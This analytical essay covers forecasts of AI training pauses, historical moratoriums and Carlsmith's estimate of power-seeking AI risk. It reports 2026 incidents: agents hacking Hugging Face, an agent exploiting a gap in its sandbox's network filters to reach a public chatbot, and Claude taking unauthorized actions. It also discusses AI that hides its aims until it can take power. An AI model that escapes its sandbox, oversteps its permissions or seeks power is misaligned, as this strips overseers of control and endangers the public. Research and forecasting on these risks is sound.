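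| Consumer genetic screening, 2013 | The US regulator later allowed some tests | A regulator restricted a new commercial product | No danger beyond the customers |
| Gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous), 2014 | The US lifted it in 2017 | One accident could harm the whole world | One government withheld its own funding |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | It collapsed in 1961, and a partial ban followed in 1963 | Rival powers feared falling behind | Other countries could detect tests in the air |
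| Human cloning | Lasting bans in many countries | One country could continue alone | Widespread moral disgust and little profit |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Lasting bans in many countries | One country could continue alone | Little military value |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month halt became part of a phase-out | An accident elsewhere caused public alarm | Other sources of energy were available |

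The essay treats the last four as lasting, which gives a base rate of 4 in 7, or 57%. But the nuclear test moratorium broke down before the treaty of 1963. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Counting that case as a failure lowers the base rate to 3 in 7, or 43%. With so few cases, reclassifying one moves the base rate by 14 points.

Both figures estimate the chance that a moratorium lasts once it has begun, not the chance that one begins. Like the list of treaties, the list of moratoriums leaves out the attempts that never produced one. In March 2023, for example, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no leading developer stopped. If we guess that four such calls failed for every moratorium that began, the seven moratoriums would come from 35 calls,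 and the chance that a call leads to a lasting ban would be 4 in 35, or 11%.

Fame can also distort the apparent ratio of short to lasting moratoriums. A ban that lasts for decades stays in the news and in the law, while a pause of a few months may leave little record unless the technology later becomes important, as recombinant DNA did.

The seven cases are not independent evidence either. Five concern biology or genetics, where scientists share professional norms and often cite the 1974 moratorium as a model. The other two concern nuclear technology, which already frightened the public. None concerns software, which people can copy at almost no cost. In the debate, the essay's author used this difference to argue that a taboo on AI would be harder to maintain than the one on cloning, because a single rich developer would need to train a system only once.

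The nuclear test moratorium is the closest analogue to a worldwide pause because it involved rival powers and a technology with great military value. It had only three members, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and it lasted less than three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. This history supports the commenter's concern about defection. But a narrower agreement can follow a failed pause, as the 1963 treaty did by banning tests in the air, underwater and in space while allowing them underground.

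### Forecasts of a pause by one company

A single company can pause without anyone else's agreement. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), Metaculus asked whether at least one of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count.

Forecasters thought this very unlikely. The community forecast was 5% when 82 people had answered, 2.5% when 85 had, and 0.1% by October 2025. A copy of the question on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, traded at 12% in late 2024 and later at 4%. In an earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether the companies would pause any model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous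 capabilities. It resolved as no for all three companies.

None of the three announced a qualifying pause before 2026, so the 12% estimate has a Brier score of 0.014 and the 2.5% estimate has a score of 0.0006. OpenAI announced its first pause less than eight months after the deadline.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI attributed the pause to the hack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

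The second pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent used a gap in its test environment's network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and any use of tools by its newest models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and, Condon reports, said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

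Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Two weeks before that report, on 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A question about announcements therefore measures what companies disclose, and they may disclose a pause only after most of it is over.

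| Condition in the Metaculus question | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three companies announces it | yes | yes | yes |
| For safety reasons | yes | yes | yes |
| All training runs above a certain size | doubtful | probably | no |
| Before 2026 | no | no | no |

Without the deadline, the answer would depend entirely on the third condition. OpenAI described the August pause by the type of training and the purpose of the models, not by size. A generous resolver might still say yes, because holding back the largest run while smaller ones continue looks like a size limit. But the company didn't say it had stopped pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The September pause fits better because it covered training in general for the most capable models, which are usually the largest.

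Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a resolver would accept the August pause and a 75% chance that they would accept the September pause. If the two rulings were independent, the chance that at least one pause counted would be 82%. But the same person would judge both, and anyone lenient enough to accept August would almost certainly accept September, so the chance is only about 75%. The resolver's strictness is a common cause of both rulings, and as in the ten-party example, it makes "at least one" less likely than it would be if they were independent.

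A shared cause changes the odds for the companies in the same way. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a 20% chance of pausing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would pause would be 49%. Under the shared cause used for the ten governments, that chance falls to 26%, while the chance that all three pause rises from 0.8% to 15%.

In 2026, the incidents with rogue agents were clearly a shared cause. They prompted "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. A forecaster who raised the chance of a pause once for the incidents and again for the letter would have counted much of the same alarm twice.

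These pauses are weak evidence about the chance of a worldwide one. They were partial, and each company could end its own whenever it was satisfied with its safeguards. In that respect they resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium more than a lasting ban. They do raise the probability of another company pause well above the old 2.5%, and OpenAI has said it expects to stop again.

Companies also have an incentive to defect from a pause. Fortune notes that a developer that slows down too much risks losing customers to a rival with a more capable model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards for all developers. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, goes further by having all frontier developers pause certain research and development if tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities. One test result could then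 lead several companies to pause at once, making joint pauses more likely and pauses by a single company rarer.

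## Carlsmith's six premises: the dispute over multiplying stages

Governments would agree to a pause mainly because they feared advanced AI, so a forecast of one depends partly on how large the danger is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of one danger, that AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about 5% by 2070. Critics have argued ever since about whether multiplying so many stages makes almost any outcome look improbable.

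### Six premises and their product

The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Here, a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

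| Premise | Claim, given those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
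| Disempowerment | This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, so the arithmetic is right. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when the incentives are weak. He treated all the numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied from 1% to 10% with his mood, and his most pessimistic inputs gave about 40%.

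The 20% chance of weak incentives covers futures in which collections of narrow tools do most of the useful work. The premise about alignment difficulty was harder to judge because it compares two engineering tasks. Training might remove most of the power-seeking that developers can observe, and they will watch for systems that hide their aims until deployment. But a company might release a system it doesn't fully trust because the system is profitable or a rival is about to release its own.

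*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) replaces the comparison with a simpler claim that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. This claim is easier to support but weaker, so a forecaster who gives it a higher probability should lower the probabilities of the later premises, which no longer assume that alignment is hard.

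In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. Since then, companies have begun selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and a forecaster could now put timelines and incentives close to 100%. With the other four probabilities unchanged, the product would rise to 9.9%, but they should probably change too, because Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for up to 50 years of progress on the problem.

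### Where society's response enters

None of the six premises mentions governments, but government action affects three of them. Regulation and liability make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy, which lowers alignment difficulty as Carlsmith defines it. The 35% chance of avoiding high-impact failures depends largely on people reacting to warning shots, early failures that reveal the danger while it is still small. The 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment allows for a late recovery, after a trillion dollars of damage.

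Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps large-scale bans. Nuclear accidents, for instance, reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were similar responses on a small scale. Such responses could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, if safe methods put careful developers at too great a disadvantage, or if misaligned systems behave well until they can take power.

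Society's response affects several premises, so it is a common cause. Suppose alignment is hard and governments and companies have a 37.5% chance of responding effectively. The example's figures are invented, but they reproduce Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

| | Effective response | No effective response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this response | 37.5% | 62.5% | |
| High-impact failures | 40% | 80% | 65% |
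| Chance of this response, given such failures | 23% | 77% | |
| Disempowerment, given such failures | 20% | 46% | 40% |
| Catastrophe by 2070, all six premises | 1.6% | 7.3% | 5.1% |

The chance that the response was effective falls from 37.5% to 23% once high-impact failures have happened, because failures are more common where the response is poor. A forecaster who learned that an effective response was certain should lower their estimate from 5.1% to 1.6%. Changing only the probability of high-impact failures would lower it to 3.2%. Lowering Carlsmith's 5% because governments will probably act would count their response twice, as it would with the LEAP panel's catastrophe forecasts.

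### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three errors. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

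Yudkowsky thought the main error was a failure to condition fully. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the estimate for the fifth stage should rise from 50%. Similarly, if a jar's jelly beans are all one color, equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans is one third, but multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives practically zero. Real cases are less obvious, and Yudkowsky warned that even people who know the rule update too little, because they react less to an imagined surprise than to a real one.

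People also avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 74% required something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without the market. The problem gets worse with more stages. If an outcome has 24 stages and a true probability of 90%, the stages must average 99.6%. A cautious person who gives each stage 95% ends up at 29%.

The last error is to ignore other routes to the outcome. The product is the probability that every listed stage happens, so it is a lower bound if the outcome can happen some other way. Carlsmith acknowledges that this applies to his 5%, and he adds a percentage point or two for it. That small addition suggests that other routes matter less here than the conditional probabilities, since modest changes to several of those can double the total.

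Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave timelines 65%, alignment difficulty 35% and everything after that 20%, which again multiplies to about 5%. He also restated it as an argument for survival and got about 95%. These are weak checks, as he admits, because he had grown used to the six premises and made all the versions consistent. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

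### Kaufman's defense of decomposition

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that future technology will revive people frozen after death (cryonics). Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in his estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote said. He had left out other routes because he thought them negligible, and he gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and simulating it, less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

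Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprises and take them all into account. One reader calculated that his numbers implied only about a 3% chance of a patient being successfully frozen and kept frozen. The reader suggested that if this happened, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, which would make most later failures less likely. With about 30 separate probabilities, nobody could be sure of having made every such adjustment.

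Kaufman's best argument for multiplying stages was that businesses do it all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate the share who pass each step and multiply. Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the final rate, which is good evidence that multiplying stages is not a fallacy in itself. But a business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so the rates it measures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith had no comparable data on how often misaligned systems lead to disaster.

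### Soares, Lifland and the case for higher numbers

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, applied his own numbers to the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The main disagreement is about whether people can still correct the problem, which accounts for a factor of 4.8, compared with 2.7 for alignment difficulty and 1.3 for timelines.

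Soares expects AI abilities to arrive in jumps. A 90% finished design for microscopic machines does not do 90% of the damage of a finished one, which might let one system overpower everyone. On this view, only systems within a narrow range of ability could cause a disaster and still be stopped, so useful warning shots would be rare. Carlsmith replied that the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then improved for years. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's comparisons, that 100,000 hours of work by trained engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds cannot.

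Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about planning. Soares thinks any system that can design something that works in the real world must plan in the dangerous sense. Carlsmith answered that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without doing everything else that might help them survive it. An AI system might plan just as narrowly. If so, strong incentives to build useful systems would not be incentives to build APS systems.

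Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, gave the premises 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, or 30% overall. He objected to the report's framing and argued for asking which states of the world would be safe instead of how catastrophe might happen. In a board game, players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, a safe position might be one in which the major developers have agreed to slow down and limited AI systems help stop anyone who tries to build a dangerous one. He also argued that readers who picture one developer making one decision forget that every developer, including later ones, has to avoid disaster.

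The arithmetic partly supports him. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it would be 64%. That chance would be lower if their failures shared a cause, as in the ten-party example. Carlsmith replied that forecasting a good future would bring in many subjects outside his report, such as human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Lifland answered that one can ask which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

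Another reader objected that a 5% chance of disaster implies 95% confidence that there won't be one, which is a strong claim about something so poorly understood. One reply was that most events described in that much detail never happen, so the probability has to come from an argument that this one will happen. Carlsmith compared the case to someone who has been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions. Others should give that person's next prediction a low probability, even if it turns out to be true.

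### Adding up too many routes

People can also make the opposite error, overestimating an outcome's probability by assigning too much to each of many routes to it. Suppose an outcome can happen by 20 separate routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. Someone who assigns 3% to each, because anything lower feels dismissive, will get 60%, and could pass 100% by listing more routes. People rarely write such sums down. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", list several routes that sound possible, and conclude that the outcome is likely.

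An argument that survival is improbable can also commit the fallacy of multiplying stages. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, whereas in Carlsmith's argument people survive if any one premise fails. If survival needed ten successes and a pessimist gave each an 80% chance, multiplying these would give an 11% chance of survival. In a fictional dialogue about AI safety, one character says that two dozen things will change between when people can correct an AI system and when they can't, and that nobody could prepare for all of them on the first attempt. The other replies that, by the same reasoning, image generators could never have worked, because they had to learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing colors. Those problems were linked, and general progress solved them together.

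A reader of the dialogue noted that developers had many attempts at image generation and that early failures did no harm. That is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that the two dozen problems are independent.

### What the reviewers' correlations show

An online essay on the fallacy used the probabilities given by Carlsmith's reviewers to test whether the premises were linked. The six premises form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of 13 or more being positive would be 0.4%. The correlations are not independent, because about a dozen people supplied all the numbers. The essay's author also had to fill in missing values for Soares by splitting his combined estimates equally, which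 can itself create correlations. The author warned readers to give the test almost no weight.

Even a much larger sample would only show how reviewers differ. Suppose one reviewer thinks two coins each have a 60% chance of heads and another thinks 40%, and both believe the tosses are independent. Their answers for the two coins are perfectly correlated, although neither believes that one toss affects the other. In the jelly bean example, every reviewer would give one third for the first bean being blue and 100% for the second if the first is blue, so their answers would not vary, although the draws are completely dependent. Each reviewer's conditional probabilities are already supposed to account for the dependence between events.

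The correlations do matter when combining the reviewers' estimates. Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11%, while averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives 5.6%. The second figure is lower because averaging first mixes the pessimists' answers, which are high throughout, with the optimists'.

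A forecaster who doesn't know which reviewer to believe should also update their trust in each one as the stages occur. Suppose one reviewer gives 10% to each of six stages and another gives 99%. If the forecaster trusts both equally, the first stage has a probability of 54.5%. If it happens, the forecaster should shift 91% of their trust to the second reviewer, which raises the probability of the next stage to 91%. Using 54.5% for all six stages gives an overall probability of 2.6%, but the correct answer is 47%, the average of the two reviewers' products.

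### Does uncertainty make a low risk more likely?

A 2022 contest essay claimed that forecasters had overestimated the risk because they ignored their uncertainty about each premise. The author asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of premises similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents human-level AI. The author then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time drawing one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds. The author's headline figure was 1.6%.

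Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities of two successive premises, with Y conditional on the first premise being true. The probability that both are true is the average of their product:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

E means the average over everything the forecaster considers possible. The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Suppose each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, so both average 50%.

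| How X and Y are linked | Possible products | Covariance | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | 0 | 25% |
| High or low together | 4%, 64% | +0.09 | 34% |
| One high when the other is low | 16%, 16% | −0.09 | 16% |

With no covariance, the uncertainty leaves the probability at 25%, the same as two certain values of 50% would give. The product is below 25% in three of the four equally likely cases, and the fourth is high enough to bring the average up to 25%. The essay is therefore right that most of the imaginary worlds can have a below-average risk, but this doesn't lower the overall risk.

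The essay's survey confirms this. The ordinary average of the simulated risks was 9.65%, almost the same as the 9.74% obtained by multiplying the average answers. The 1.6% came from a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low values more influence. It can't be the overall probability of catastrophe, because 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%, and those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the average risk. The 1.6% also depended on a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

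The random draws also removed the covariance between each respondent's answers. When each respondent's answers stay together, the average risk is 17.3%, nearly twice the simulated average. Mixing answers also inflates the share of safe worlds. With the two experts who give 10% and 99% at every stage, half of the original forecasts are below 3%, but when a computer picks an expert at random for each stage, 89% of the results are below 3%.

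The essay borrowed its method from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord asked why humans see no alien civilizations. The uncertain quantity there is the number of civilizations. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilizations and none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. In the AI case, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, so its average is the probability a bettor needs.

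The spread can still help researchers decide what to investigate. The essay compares it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Finding out who did the wiring is valuable because the owner would repair it only if the bad electrician had done it. The same reasoning supports research into which of the premises about AI are true.

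### The superforecasters' numbers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the same six premises. Carlsmith published their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
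| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that developers would face a hard alignment problem (42% against 21%). Given such a problem, they thought catastrophe about 50 times less likely than he did. Their 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure is close to his 14%, so most of the difference comes from the last two premises. Carlsmith considers the last one largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for little. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would still give them an overall probability of only 0.5%.

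The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole outcome was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the stages. Some of them may have made the errors Yudkowsky described, but a product of medians can also differ from the median of the individual products. For the nine reviewers with complete answers, the product of the medians is 9.6%, while the median of the nine products is 3.5%. This gap is in the opposite direction from the superforecasters', so it can't be a measure of the fallacy.

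In separate questions, the superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrived by then, the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The later deadline could explain why this figure is higher than 1%. The 40% is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but doubts that they differ enough to explain the gap.

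Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The written reviews had not persuaded him, superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people who were less worried than he was. But he accepted that he had to lower it a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it.

### Should governments use such numbers?

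In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to any government use of these estimates, though not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification, and that forecasters can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record.

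They find none of these for AI catastrophe. Insurers have data on millions of drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics. Past industrial revolutions and animal extinctions are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. That leaves personal judgments, which vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

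Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against the other estimates policymakers use. A forecast of a veto in California, for example, can start from thousands of earlier bills. In Carlsmith's chain, the premise about timelines is a forecast of a technical milestone, which is a kind of forecast they accept. Their objection applies fully to the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where the estimates also differ most.

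Their argument about track records uses two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. But they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck far outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough on the same assumptions. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. That is still a lot of forecasts, and skill at forecasting rare events in other fields might not carry over to AI.

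Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and communities concerned about the risk can reward members for high numbers. Carlsmith concedes a similar point, noting that most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might be too optimistic, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader can accept that principle of government without concluding that the true risk is low.

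Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The best short reply came from a reader of their essay, who said that uncertainty is a problem for both sides and asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class.

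Defenders of numerical estimates add that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told Carlsmith's reviewers that even rough probabilities were better than words such as "plausible". Without numbers, nobody would have known that superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment and far less worried about what would follow. Some of the variation in estimates may also come from the deadlines. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that skeptical and concerned forecasters disagreed less when they considered the risk over longer periods. The two groups also named different near-term events that would change their minds.

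Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build the systems, and the same companies make them more capable and more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Carlsmith's 5% already includes whatever response he expects from society. In the invented example above, 5.1% was a weighted average of 1.6% with an effective response and 7.3% without one. The case for a policy depends on the difference between those two numbers, but a 5.1% average could come from a large difference or none.

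## Conditional questions: which policies and events would change a forecast

Forecasters can try to estimate a policy's effect by asking conditional questions about how probable an outcome is with the policy and without it. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that spring's open letter calling for a six-month AI pause, put such questions to about 20 AI researchers, policy experts and professional forecasters. Aldred (2023) reports the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*.

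The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. Participants identified developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the organizers wrote forecasting questions about the most important developments. Most of the questions concerned either the chance of a policy if some event happened first, or the chance of a dangerous development if a policy was in force.

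### Two policies and one kind of self-improvement

The participants considered a narrow form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better at improving themselves. Programs such as Auto-GPT, released that spring, wrap a language model in software that lets it work through a task on its own. The software sends requests to the model through an API, a connection between programs. Such a system might improve its wrapper, then use the better wrapper to make further improvements to the wrapper.

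One possible policy was to restrict API access so that models couldn't make the calls this requires. Another was an export control banning anyone in the US from openly releasing a language model above a certain level of ability.

| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Self-improvement if adopted | Self-improvement otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| API limits | 7% | 67% | 90% |
| API limits and export controls | 5% | 60% | 90% |

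By the law of total probability, the second row gives an overall chance of self-improvement of

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%

The first row gives 88.4%, so the two rows agree. If campaigners raised the chance of both policies from 5% to 15%, and the conditional probabilities stayed the same, the overall figure would be

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 90% = 85.5%

Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of either policy could have a high impact for anyone worried about this kind of self-improvement. But if campaigners made the policies ten points more likely, the forecast would fall by only three points, a tenth of the 30-point gap.

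The two rows also suggest that API limits would do little alone. If both policies have a 5% chance and API limits have a 7% chance, then export controls accompany API limits in five cases out of seven. The 67% in the first row then implies that the chance of self-improvement with API limits alone is about 85%, only five points below the 90% without them. This is a rough inference from rounded medians, but it gives some reason to doubt the workshop's enthusiasm for API limits as a separate policy.

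### When a conditional probability is not an effect

The participants were estimating how common self-improvement would be in futures where the US had adopted both policies. Those futures would also differ from the rest in other ways, including whatever had persuaded a reluctant government to act. The gap between 60% and 90% therefore can't be assumed to be the effect of the policies alone, although the 85.5% figure depends on that assumption.

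An AI incident is the obvious example of an event that could change a forecast. Participants put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. They defined such a catastrophe loosely, as a disaster that leads a senior official of the US, the UK, France, Russia or China to express concern in public. In the workshop's scenario for a lasting pause, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads governments to agree to the pause.

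An incident could also make developers more careful without any new law. It would then be a common cause, raising the chance of the policies and lowering the chance of self-improvement. Suppose an incident has a 20% chance, and the US adopts both policies in 20% of the futures with one and 1.25% of those without. The overall chance of adoption is still 5%. These invented chances of self-improvement then reproduce the workshop's figures:

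| | Both policies | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 54% | 64% |
| No incident | 85% | 95% |
| Average | 60% | 90% |

The policies lower the risk by ten points whether or not there is an incident. The average risk is 30 points lower with the policies than without them because 80% of the futures with the policies include an incident, compared with 17% of the others. Campaigners who made the policies ten points more likely without changing the chance of an incident would lower the risk by one point, not three.

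An incident can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If it mainly shows that AI is closer to improving itself than people thought, governments will adopt the policies in the most dangerous futures. Suppose the chance of self-improvement without the policies is 98% after an incident and 88% otherwise. The workshop's figures would then imply that the policies lower the risk by 36 points. The figures of 60% and 90% are therefore compatible with either a small or a very large effect.

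Asking about each policy separately for futures with and without an incident would help. The organizers could also describe how the policy came about, for example by a narrow vote in Congress before any incident. Participants would then be comparing similar futures, though neither approach removes every common cause.

The medians are also fragile because only five or six people answered each question. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the median is 5%, but removing the 1% answer raises it to 7.5%. Some of the workshop's answers are also hard to reconcile. The median estimate for the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI was four, with a middle range of two to seven, but participants gave at least a 51% chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030. The questions may have covered different dates, but with such small groups, the choice of respondents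 could also explain the gap.

Later events suggest that the group underestimated how soon some things would happen. It gave a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 arguably did so within six months, which would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.72. The group also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and those developers have long since surpassed it.

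By early December 2026, the US had adopted neither the kind of API limits the workshop discussed nor a ban on openly releasing powerful models. But its June directive had barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. On Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), 93 forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the government would do this before 2026, and the directive came less than six months after that deadline. The government acted because of a jailbreak, so anyone estimating the directive's effect on safety would have to separate it from the jailbreak's effect.

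### Choosing indicators with conditional trees

The workshop's organizers chose questions by discussing them with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions would be most informative to forecasters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then looked for events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

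Most interviewees built a path of indicators over two or three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each indicator, they said what their forecast of extinction would be if it occurred. The interviews lasted about an hour, and interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the most valuable questions.

The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the staff used their answers to help choose a shortlist for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts answered some of the questions. On average, the eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 17%.

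An indicator in the trees can be valuable because it reveals how dangerous AI is, even if it doesn't cause the danger and preventing it would make nobody safer. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether an indicator is a cause, but a government choosing a policy does.

### Computing the value of information

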